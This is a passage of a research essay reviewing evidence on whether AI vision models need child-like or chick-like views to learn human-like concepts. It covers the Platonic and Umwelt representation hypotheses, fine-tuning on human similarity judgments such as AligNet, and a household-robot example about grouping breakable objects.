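| 10 layers, altered copies of each image | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 4 layers, neighbouring frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |

The largest network beat the chicks' average before any training, so matching the chicks' score on this test is not evidence of learning like a chick. The smallest network provides much better evidence. It started near chance and used no cropping or recolouring, so nearly all its gain came from pairing frames within about 300 milliseconds of each other. This shows that a week with one object contains enough information for a simple learner, given a probe to read it out.

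Pandey and colleagues also tried a test without labels. They trained a decoder to redraw the familiar object from the network's representation, then checked whether it redrew that object more accurately than an unfamiliar one. It did for the convolutional network and for three of the four transformers. However, the reported statistics imply a difference of only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the advantage for the familiar object was small.

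The networks that learned from time scored lower on roughly the same angles as the chicks did. For nearly all of these networks, scores across the 12 sets of angles correlated with the chicks' average about as well as an individual chick's scores did. This match is more informative than a similar average score, although some angles may be hard for any learner because they hide the features that distinguish the two objects.

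The researchers then replaced the chick views with head-camera video from adults. Of 11 networks, seven did better with the adult video, two did better with the chick views, and two showed no clear difference. Because a network can pass the chick's test without a chick's views, passing it can't show that those views are special.

#### Where networks and chicks differ

A failure that a model shares with an animal can be more informative than a shared success. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* repeated the line-drawing experiment with networks that learned from neighbouring frames. Transformers learned from solid objects and failed with outlines, as the chicks did. Convolutional networks learned from both, which makes them worse models of how chicks respond to outlines. The views and the learning objective were the same, so the structure built into the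 convolutional networks probably explains the difference.

Differences become much larger when a network has to control a body. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) used simple networks to control 312 virtual chicks that could move around the chamber. Of the real chicks, 87% recognised their object from new angles, compared with 5% of the virtual chicks. Another 21% of the virtual chicks consistently went to the wrong object, which looked more like the picture they had grown up with.

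This comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks because they were rewarded for seeing something new, while imprinted chicks want something familiar. Only 37% of the virtual chicks developed any preference for their object.

Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) fixed this in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* by rewarding the virtual chicks for keeping the object large in their view. All the basic virtual chicks learned to approach it. But the task was harder because the object had always appeared against the same background, and the test used new ones. Every real chick recognised its object on the new backgrounds, but none of the virtual chicks did.

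A learner could not work out from the views alone that the background didn't matter, because the object and background always appeared together. Under the content theorem, both count as content. Even the right views were not enough without a learner that could separate the object from the background. The real chicks must have had some way of doing this, perhaps by noticing that only the object moved.

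A probe trained with labels can find information about an object even if a representation contains much more about the background, as can a mapping fitted to odd-one-out answers. A chick has to act on its representation without labels to help it pick out the object.

#### Grouping new objects by shape

*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) comes closer to testing concepts. The researchers showed networks 16 new objects, made from four shapes and four colours, and measured whether the networks' representations were more similar for objects of the same shape or the same colour. Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour, but after training in a virtual chamber with one rotating object, they grouped them by shape.

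The researchers then limited where the virtual chick could look or move. With fewer different views of the object, the networks did not learn to group by shape. This direct test of cause and effect in a model supports the idea that variety of views matters more than the number of objects.

But the software also recoloured 80% of the training images and turned 20% grey. This trains a network to ignore colour, so the networks' preference for shape did not come from the chick's views alone. To address this, Pandey and colleagues replaced the software edits with a simulated human retina. Cones, which detect colour, are concentrated at the centre of the retina, so a cup gives a more colourful signal when someone looks straight at it than when it is off to one side. If a brain has to match these two signals, the eye itself may provide a mild kind of recolouring.

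Even a newly hatched chick has had some visual training. Before birth or hatching, waves of activity spread across the retina without any light. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on simulated waves with settings based on chicks. Early layers became sensitive to the orientation of edges, and later layers grouped objects by shape more than colour, perhaps partly because the waves presumably contained no colour. Still, if chicks learn from such waves, an ability they have on their first day could come from that learning rather than from innate knowledge or what they saw in the chamber.

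### Applying the results to people

Scrambled films changed rats' visual neurons, fast or irregular movement impaired chicks' recognition, and false pairs changed both monkeys' neurons and people's judgments. Because the evidence comes from several species, human brains probably also use closeness in time to decide which views belong together. Researchers therefore have good reason to build this rule into a model of a child.

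The chicks provide weaker evidence about how much experience a child needs. Wood and Wood argue that birds and mammals process sensory information with similar circuits, even though birds' circuits form clusters instead of layers. But a chick has to recognise its mother within days, and evolution may have given it special machinery for this. In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2026) also study visual preferences that chicks have before they have seen anything. Human babies can't walk for about a year, and their blurred early vision makes their first views quite different from a chick's.

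Monkeys are closer to us, but the results of the face experiments don't transfer easily to us either. People born blind can have a face region that responds to touch, while Arcaro and colleagues' monkeys could see and had no face patch. The monkeys may have used the cortex that would have processed faces for other things they saw, while in blind people no other visual category competed for it. If so, the effect of leaving out one kind of view depends on what the learner sees instead.

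None of these experiments tested whether an animal groups different things as a person would. A chick that prefers its own object even when it sees it from a new angle may not treat a similar object as the same kind of thing.

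## Checking whether human-like views were necessary

A model can agree with people fairly well without learning from human-like views, such as a cup turning in someone's hands. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested models that learned from captioned web photographs. After fitting, these models matched about 60% of people's odd-one-out choices, against an estimated ceiling of about 67%. If models can agree with people this well after learning from web photographs, it is hard to see how human-like views could be necessary.

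How much of the brain's response networks can explain depends on the test pictures. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022) compared networks with brain scans of people looking at objects. In the most advanced visual region it examined, networks trained without labels accounted for 94% of the explainable variation when the pictures showed objects in different orientations, but only 32% when they showed a varied set of inanimate objects.

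### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this agreement arises because neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are like two shadows of the same thing, and a good enough learner could work out what the thing is like from either. If the hypothesis is right, the views a model is trained on might affect how quickly it learns, but not what it eventually learns.

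Huh and colleagues measured how similar two models are by comparing their nearest neighbours. For each picture, they found the ten others that each model represents as most similar to it, then counted how many the two models had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks shared many neighbours, while weaker models differed more from each other. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with a vision model's. A language model never sees anything, so it is the most extreme case of learning about the visible world without human-like views.

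Huh and colleagues offer two main reasons for convergence. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a model that has to do many tasks. Larger models can also represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best one. But people choose the tasks, so models could converge because they all have to do what people want, not because there is only one good way to represent the world.

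They also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world. For Huh and colleagues' learners, the similarity of two events $a$ and $b$ is

$$\operatorname{sim}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is how often the two occur together. This holds whether the learner gets pictures of the events or words about them.

However, the formula depends on which events occur together, and that depends on the views. As an invented example, suppose that in one home, a dog is in view 10% of the time, a sofa 20% of the time, and both 6% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would appear together 2% of the time, so the logarithm is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. In a collection of web photographs with the same totals but only 1% showing both, it is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.7$. Ideal learners in the two settings would learn different similarities between dogs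 and sofas. The theory implies that pictures and words produce the same similarities if they describe the same events, but not that a toddler and a web-trained model will learn the same ones.

### Tests of convergence in 2026

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison between vision and language with many more pictures. With the 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues had used, DINOv2 and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. When the neighbours could come from 15 million pairs, the models shared only 0.8%. That is far from a shared representation, though still far above chance, which is less than one in a million.

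In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbours are other cars in both the vision model and the language model, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions about the same make of car for the language model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Between pairs of vision models, the nearest neighbours still matched as the collection grew.

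Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the other measures, which compare the whole structure of two representations, tend to rise as networks get wider and deeper, even if the representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and counted only the similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. After the correction, one such measure's correlation with how good the language model was fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

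Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on a common overall structure. Koepke and colleagues think even this result is about broad categories, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is the nearest 1%. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that some broader structure also survives the correction, but that agreement weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that shared neighbours are evidence for one of the weakest kinds of agreement, although the original claim is about the strictest.

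The weaker kind of convergence may be enough for easy odd-one-out questions. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, any model that separates animals from household objects will pick the candelabra as the odd one out. Choosing between a cup, a mug and a teapot depends on structure within a category, where the convergence seems to stop.

### Features that most vision models share

Vision models have more in common with each other than with a language model. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, studied more than 200,000 dimensions from networks that differed in their starting weights, design or training task. They tested how well they could predict each dimension from every other network in the same set, and took the median as its universality. They also tested how well they could predict each dimension from brain scans of eight people looking at the same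 872 photographs.

Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A small share appeared in nearly all the networks, and these were also the easiest to predict from the brain. The correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.65 across designs and 0.68 across tasks. Universal dimensions tend to carry more of a network's variation, and when Chen and Bonner controlled for this, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.32. When they reduced each trained network to its five most universal dimensions, its RSA match with the brain was about as good as before.

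In a late layer, the most universal of these shared dimensions grouped pictures into people, animals, food and sports, so the networks share more than edges and colours. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these matched the brain much less well, so learning must account for much of the result.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extended this to odd-one-out choices. They used the THINGS pictures to reduce each of 162 models to 50 dimensions, then measured each dimension's universality, meaning how consistently it recurred in other models. Models with more universal dimensions agreed with people more (a correlation of 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions matched 42% of people's choices and the other half matched 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference between the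 halves is reliable, but 42% is far below the ceiling.

Chen and Bonner are cautious about the cause, noting that the networks in their main analyses shared a "visual diet", meaning the images they learned from. In a preliminary check, they compared networks trained on photographs of objects, cluttered scenes, faces or places, and again found some shared dimensions that matched the brain best. But people had taken all of those photographs too, so the check could not show whether human-like views were necessary.

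Evidence also suggests that more web data doesn't keep bringing models closer to people. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that models predicted the activity of monkeys' visual neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, and then got worse. They also asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object. The model that best matched their choices accounted for about half of the variation, and more accurate models did considerably worse. This suggests that the differences from people aren't just mistakes that models have yet to correct, because those should shrink as accuracy rises.

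### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for why models and people agree. An organism's *Umwelt*, a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, is the part of the world that it can sense and that is relevant to what it does. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and has no use for much of what people notice. According to the hypothesis, two systems have similar representations to the extent that they have similar surroundings, senses, bodies and goals.

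Bosch and colleagues argue that web-trained models already share much of the human Umwelt. People took the photographs, mostly of human surroundings, and named the categories that many of the models learn. Researchers developed even the self-supervised methods to be useful for human tasks. So the agreement between models and people may show only that researchers have sampled a small range of possible learners.

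Part of this is photographer bias. A person who photographs a cup has chosen it as worth looking at, moved to where the handle is visible, and put the cup near the middle of the frame. Toddlers select and frame objects in much the same way with their eyes and hands, which helps explain why Yu and colleagues' random crops of toddlers' video were worse training data than crops around the toddlers' gaze.

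The reply leaves open whether a model needs images in which someone has chosen what to look at, but it is stronger against the claim that a model needs continuous views. Web photographs don't show the same cup turning, moving behind a teapot and coming back, so the success of models trained on them is good evidence that continuous views aren't necessary for a considerable degree of agreement with humans. They might still be necessary for the agreement these models lack.

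The Umwelt hypothesis is also hard to test unless its supporters commit to predictions in advance. Bosch and colleagues accept that all animals may share some basic features, such as a way of representing solid obstacles. If a very unusual model agreed with people, someone could always find a constraint they shared to explain the agreement.

### Models trained on images that people don't normally see

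A model trained only on satellite images would be a better test, because it would never see a cup at eye level or anything that a person had framed. The two hypotheses make different predictions about it:

| | Platonic hypothesis | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people at first | Low | Low |
| Effect of much more data and a larger model | The gap closes | Part of the gap remains |
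| Differences that remain | Errors from incomplete learning | Regular differences that suit the model's own images and goals |

Huh and colleagues qualify the Platonic prediction by acknowledging that different sensors may capture different information, which could stop models from converging completely. For example, touch can reveal an apple's shape but not its colour, and no number of satellite images will show the inside of a kitchen.

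Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, ran the experiment closest to this test. They trained three DINOv3 models of the same design from scratch, each on 10 million images. One learned from human-centred pictures, including Instagram posts and street views, one from satellite images, and one from microscope images of cells. They then fitted a linear mapping from each model to the brain activity of people looking at photographs.

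Training on any of the three kinds of image made the model more similar to the brain. But the model trained on human-centred images became the most similar, both in how well it predicted brain activity and in how closely the order of its layers followed the order of processing in the brain. The advantage appeared even in the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges.

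This slightly favours the Umwelt hypothesis. Raugel and colleagues compared the three kinds of image at only one model size and one amount of data, while the Platonic prediction concerns what happens as both grow. The people in the scanner looked at ordinary photographs, which are unlike the training images of a model trained only on cells. All three models used the same training method, so the experiment tests the subject matter of the images, not the view scheme. It also doesn't measure how the models group things.

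A fairer test of grouping would use things that people see and satellites photograph, such as roads, rivers, orchards and car parks. Researchers could ask people to pick the odd one out from sets of aerial pictures of these, then compare how well the satellite model and a model trained on ordinary photographs match those choices.

### What differences in training images explain

Existing models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation across all of them can't show which difference matters. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models, drawn from a set of 224, that differed mainly in one respect. They measured how well every model in the set predicted brain activity, using 1.8 billion regressions and about 50,000 representational similarity analyses.

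| What differed | Example | Effect on the match with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional networks and transformers | Very small |
| Objective | Matching views, or matching pictures with captions | Very small |
| Training images | Different image collections | The largest and most consistent |

Conwell and colleagues (2021) had already found a small effect of architecture in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us*, where leaving out convolution made little difference. They did find clear effects of task, with models trained on categorisation or self-supervision doing relatively well.

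*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* gives more detail about the training images in a large study that appears to be the 2024 one. Moving from the usual ImageNet to a much larger version made no significant difference, but collections of objects led to a much better match than collections of only places or only faces. This helps explain why Mahner and colleagues found that training data had little effect on how universal a model's dimensions were. They compared the two versions of ImageNet and several large sets of captioned web images, all of which are broad. The choice of images seems to matter most when a collection leaves out entire categories.

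In this work, "visual diet" means the collection of images, not how a learner moves through them or which images it treats as showing the same thing. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) use the term the same way in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. Their ImageNet-trained model developed very few units that respond selectively to bodies, and they suggest that ImageNet may have too little variety in how people stand and interact. They propose changing the diet while keeping the architecture and objective fixed, and mention SAYCam as one option.

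So Conwell and colleagues' result is a good reason to think that a model's experience matters, but weak evidence that human-like views matter. They also found that many models predicted the brain about equally well even though their representations clearly differed, and they suspect that the standard methods are too flexible. A better match with the brain also may not mean more human-like groupings. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity* cites evidence that training on an ecologically motivated image collection improves the match with the brain, but Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training on Ecoset, whose makers had a similar aim, lowered models' agreement with people's odd-one-out choices.

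### An experiment that would isolate the views

No single pair of models can separate everything that makes a child's views unusual. Three comparisons would get most of the way:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs made from altered copies of one frame, or from one object at two moments | The footage | The view scheme |
| Video that follows the wearer's head, or that points in random directions | The homes, the hours and the view scheme | Where the camera points |
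| Head-camera video, or web video | The hours, the variety and the view scheme | Who is filming, and why |

The second comparison would test photographer bias directly. A researcher could mount a 360-degree camera on someone's head to record every direction. Software could then cut out one video that follows the head and another that points in a random direction for a few seconds at a time. In a recording made in a kitchen, both videos would show the same room over the same period, but only the first would keep returning to objects the person turned toward, such as a cup.

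All three comparisons need four controls.

The first is equal hours of video, with the same number of frames per hour and the same amount of training. An hour of video at five frames a second contains 18,000 frames, but most are nearly identical to their neighbours, so counting images alone would exaggerate how much a model has seen.

Equal diversity is harder. Orhan and Lake's comparison of a child's video with Kinetics matched the hours but not the variety, since 200 hours of Kinetics contains at least 72,000 separate clips. One way to measure variety is the effective number of objects in a category,

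$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of views that show object $i$. Suppose a child sees 14 cups. One accounts for 48% of the views, two for 15% each, and the other eleven for 2% each. The effective number is then only about 3.6, whereas 14 cups seen equally often would give 14. A researcher should match the two sets by making the web video as repetitive as the child's, because repetition is part of what a child sees. A second run with the natural difference in variety would show how much that difference matters.

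The third control is the objective. Both models need the same loss, network and number of negatives. Only the rule for choosing positive pairs should change, and only in the first comparison.

Finally, the researcher has to control for language. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict a language model's representation of a picture's caption. These networks matched higher visual areas better than networks trained on category labels for the same pictures. If only the web-trained model learned from captions, its advantage could come from the words. Language can also affect a dataset that has no captions. ImageNet's makers, for example, collected its photographs by searching for nouns. The cleanest approach is to choose footage without using words, train both models without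 language, then repeat the experiment with the same amount of speech or text for each.

Each version needs several training runs, since two runs of the same design can differ by chance. The test should include both clean photographs and frames from ordinary homes, because either kind alone would favour one of the models.

### What the results would mean for natural abstractions

The natural abstractions hypothesis requires less than the Platonic one, so Koepke and colleagues' results are less of a problem for it. Learners can share concepts without agreeing on every distance between them. For example, a vision model and a language model that both separate cars from boats could share those two concepts, even if one arranges cars by pose and the other by make.

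If models trained on human-like views and models trained on other views agreed with people equally well, that would be some evidence for the hypothesis and against the claim that human-like views are necessary. The evidence would be much stronger if models trained on images from the randomly pointed camera and the satellite also formed the same groupings, because then the agreement couldn't come from people's choices about what to photograph.

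If human-like views gave better agreement but the gap closed with more data, this would also fit the hypothesis. The views would help a model reach natural concepts with less data. Researchers would have to train each model on several amounts of data to detect this, since a comparison at only one amount can't show whether the gap is closing or permanent.

If the gap stayed the same size as the data grew, that would count against a strong version of the hypothesis, at least for the concepts tested. But it matters whether the model has learned different concepts or merely lacks some. For example, a model trained on satellite images would be unable to group cups because its training data doesn't show them.

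Researchers could separate these cases by training every model further on the same small set of ordinary photographs and measuring how many each needs before it groups new objects as people do. If the satellite model needed only slightly more than the others, its earlier training had probably taught it something general about how to divide the world into objects. If it needed as many as an untrained network, the satellite images had taught it nothing useful about everyday objects. If it needed more than an untrained network, it had learned a way of dividing up the world that made ours harder to learn, which would be the most direct evidence against the hypothesis.

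## Using human-like pretraining to align AI concepts with people's

Even if a model can learn human-like concepts without human-like views, a developer might deliberately choose its training views to bring its concepts closer to ours. People use human concepts to give instructions, state their values and follow explanations. A robot that tries to obey "don't touch the medicine" will still fail if its concept of medicine leaves out loose pills.

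Concept alignment aims to give AI systems the concepts people use. Human-like pretraining is one way to do this, but some alternatives are cheaper and better supported by evidence.

### How mismatched concepts cause mistakes

*Concept Alignment*, by Rane and colleagues, gives examples of AI systems that attached our words to different things. One image classifier learned to label pictures "wolf" if they had snow in the background, because its makers had deliberately chosen training pictures that would produce this mistake. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The car's software did not recognise that pedestrians cross in such places. People's concepts can also differ from each other's. A young child who thinks a taller glass always holds more juice may disagree with an adult about a fair share, even if both want to be fair.

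Mismatched concepts can also mislead a system that learns what people want by watching them. Rane and colleagues (2023) tested this with simulated mazes, which they explain with a story about a woman called Alice. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A standard program confidently inferred that she preferred fast food. A program that also accounted for what Alice might not have noticed got her preference right, as did 70% of the 100 people who saw the same routes.

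They also give an upper limit on how much reward the standard program could lose:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $D$ measures how far an action's real effects can differ from those the person expects. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $R_{\max}$ is 1, total rewards can't differ by more than 20. But when someone wrongly believes a door is locked, $D$ is 2 and the formula gives a limit of 180. The formula therefore doesn't show that the loss is large in a case like Alice's, and the simulation is better evidence.

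This experiment supports human-like pretraining less than it might seem to. The program had a better map of the city than Alice did, but it wrongly treated her map as identical to its own. Even a system with all our concepts would have to work out which ones a person is using.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested more directly whether judging similarity as people do helps a system learn values. Their program chose among short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and received people's ratings of how moral its choices were. It used similarity scores from a language model to guess the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. Programs with more human-like similarity scores chose fewer immoral actions while learning and did better on 25 new actions. In simulations, using very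 inaccurate scores was worse than using none. All the actions were described in text, so the experiment doesn't show that visual training would help in the same way.

Shared concepts may also make systems easier to explain. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that models that better matched people's broad similarity judgments were easier for people to interpret. Accuracy on ordinary tasks had no significant link to interpretability, though six models are too few to rule one out.

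### Learning from few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, explain why agreement with people should help a model learn from a few examples. Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cup than a bowl?" If the student's similarities differ from the teacher's, some answers will mislead the student. When a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers are wrong for the student, each one carries only

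$$C = 1 + \epsilon\log_2\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of useful information. With 10% wrong, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a student who agrees perfectly. With 40% wrong, it needs about 34 times as many, and with 50% wrong, it learns nothing. If 90% are wrong, the student can reverse every answer and do as well as with 10% wrong. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at medium agreement.

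To test this, they compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The table shows accuracy on three sets of difficult pictures, averaged over five models at each level of agreement.

| Pictures | Highest agreement | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other versions of objects | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
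| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Learning from a few examples showed the same pattern. In a fit that allowed for the U shape, agreement with people explained about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per category. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

I find the high end of the curve more convincing than the low end. According to the theory, low agreement helps only if a model disagrees with people on more than half of the questions, but "lowest" here means only the lowest of the 491 models. The BEiT models combined very low agreement with good few-shot learning, so the low end may partly reflect how particular models were built. The results are also correlations between existing models. A stronger test would be to increase one model's agreement with people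 and see whether it improves.

### Training directly on human judgments

AligNet does this. Lukas Muttenthaler, who also led the 2022 comparison of networks on odd-one-out choices, developed it with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, describe three stages:

1. **Make a teacher.** They took SigLIP, a model that had learned to match images with text, and fitted a linear transformation to people's odd-one-out answers on THINGS. The fit also used estimates of how uncertain people were about each triplet. The teacher matched 61.7% of test answers, against a ceiling they put at 66.7%.
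2. **Generate new judgments.** They used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, then made triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave each possible answer a probability, which let them produce as many judgments as they needed.
3. **Fine-tune other models.** They trained a range of existing models, called students, to give the same probabilities as the teacher.

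For each triplet, the student minimises

$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer $i$. A penalty for changing the student's parameters helps to preserve what it already knew. Take the earlier model that rejected the wolf 62% of the time and the sofa 38%. If the teacher rejects the sofa 88% of the time, the wolf 10% and the dog 2%, the loss is about 0.61, and it reaches zero when the student gives the same probabilities.

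Muttenthaler and colleagues then collected a new set of odd-one-out answers from 473 people, called Levels, with three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Models before | Models after | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

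The gains were largest for broad categories, where some models had scored near chance. A model's score can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other, because the score counts matches with the majority and individuals often differ from it. Before fine-tuning, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, probably because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals.

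The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad questions, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Fine-tuning improved other abilities too. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and on photographs that fool most models it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are much better evidence that human-like similarities are useful than a correlation would be. In a separate test of nine AligNet models, Mahner and colleagues found that agreement with people on odd-one-out choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The models also predicted activity in the higher visual cortex better (a correlation of 0.40, up from 0.35), although they weren't trained to do so.

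Human judgments account for only part of AligNet's success, because the teacher model had already learned from a huge number of captions. Training on odd-one-out answers makes the odd-one-out test less informative, since a model may improve at the test without improving at anything else. But AligNet also led to gains in learning from a single example, which suggests that its benefits extend beyond that test.

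AligNet may also make the views used in pretraining matter less. The student models had learned in very different ways, but fine-tuning brought them to nearly the same level on broad questions. If that holds for models trained on head-camera video, human-like views would add little to broad groupings after AligNet fine-tuning. They might still help with fine distinctions, where AligNet helped less.

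### Comparing the methods

| Method | Evidence of human-like grouping | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on head-camera video | Almost none | Recording and protecting video of family life | Learning rooms instead of objects |
| Human-like view selection on ordinary data | Little, but better recognition of objects from new angles | Software to find gaze or handled objects | Pairing views of different objects |
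| Language supervision | Good | Low, since captions are plentiful | Sharing a word without sharing the concept |
| Training on similarity judgments | The best | Millions of human answers, though THINGS already has them | Copying one general kind of similarity |

Nobody has compared all four fairly, but Muttenthaler and colleagues tested some related alternatives on Levels. Models trained on Ecoset's more human-centred photographs again matched human judgments poorly. Two versions of Google's Gemini that handle both images and text did about as well as the better vision models, but clearly worse than the AligNet models.

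Training directly on people's judgments also worked better than training on language for social scenes. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) fine-tuned video models on people's judgments of which scenes were similar. One model went from explaining 4% of the variation in these judgments to 16%, while a control that learned from a language model reached 12%. The highest possible score is about 21% because people's answers are inconsistent.

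Much coarser labels may also work. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) split ImageNet into eight groups, using the three directions along which an existing network's representations varied most. They then trained new networks from scratch to sort photographs into these groups. Each label carries at most three bits, far less information than a month of a toddler's video. By RSA, the new networks matched people's similarity judgments better than any other network tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. The choice of groups matters, since networks trained on groups based on raw pixels matched brain activity poorly. RSA gives high scores to networks that capture broad divisions, which are what these networks learn, so they may be much worse at separating mugs from teacups.

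To get human-like groupings today, I would start with a model trained on captioned images and fine-tune it on similarity judgments. I would add human-like view selection if the system has to recognise objects from every side. Pretraining on head-camera video is useful for studying how children learn, but it is currently a poor way to align a model's concepts with people's.

### A robot that puts away breakable things

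A task can change this ranking. Suppose a family tells its home robot to "put away the breakable things". The kitchen table has a wine glass, a plastic tumbler that looks like glass, an egg, a steel saucepan, and a china mug lying on its side behind a cereal box.

| What goes wrong | Example | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't recognise an object from an unusual side | It misses the mug | Views of handled objects |
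| It groups things by where they usually are | It treats the saucepan like the wine glass | Training on similarity judgments |
| It doesn't know what breaks | It leaves the egg | Language, or labels for fragility |
| It misunderstands "put away" | It puts the glass where a toddler can reach it | Feedback from the family |
| It ignores the instruction | It clears the whole table | Training and testing of its actions |

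"Breakable" is difficult because it cuts across the usual kinds of object. Given the wine glass, the tumbler and the egg, most people would probably pick the egg as the odd one out. A robot trained on such answers would learn to group the two drinking vessels, but this instruction requires it to group the glass with the egg. In 1983, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou called groups that people form for a purpose "ad hoc categories". *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* found that even AligNet models matched people better when their measure of similarity could change with context. But the context in that study was another picture, whereas a robot would need to get it from the instruction.

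A more direct method is to train a model on labels for the property itself. In *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of household objects from first-person video and asked which was more fragile. An existing model that handled images and text agreed with people on 78.4% of test pairs. After fine-tuning on labels for fragility and seven other properties, it agreed on 94.6%. A language model that received only the objects' names scored 64.9%, no better than always giving the most common answer, so the model needs to see the objects. Fine-tuning also raised agreement about density, which was not in the training labels, from 54.2% to 70.3%. The original model is now old, and a current one would probably need less fine-tuning.

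The robot also has to decide what to do when it is unsure. If breaking a glass is 50 times as bad as handling a plastic tumbler too carefully, it should treat an object as breakable whenever the probability is above $1/51$, or about 2%. A robot that is 99% sure each clear cup is plastic will break glasses if it is wrong more often than it expects. Well-calibrated uncertainty may therefore matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

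Feedback from the family can be slow to collect. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that collecting 200 rankings of a robot's behaviour took about a day for one task. They adapted the robot's vision to what the user cared about using a small number of rankings, then used the adapted vision to generate more rankings automatically. This cut the human feedback needed by a factor of five on tasks such as picking up a bag of chips without crushing it.

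Training on human-like views could even make a robot worse. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that a robot's representation has to include what people care about. Their example is a robot carrying a coffee mug, which may need to consider the mug's orientation. A model trained to treat every view of a turning mug as the same may discard that information, and the robot could then spill the coffee.

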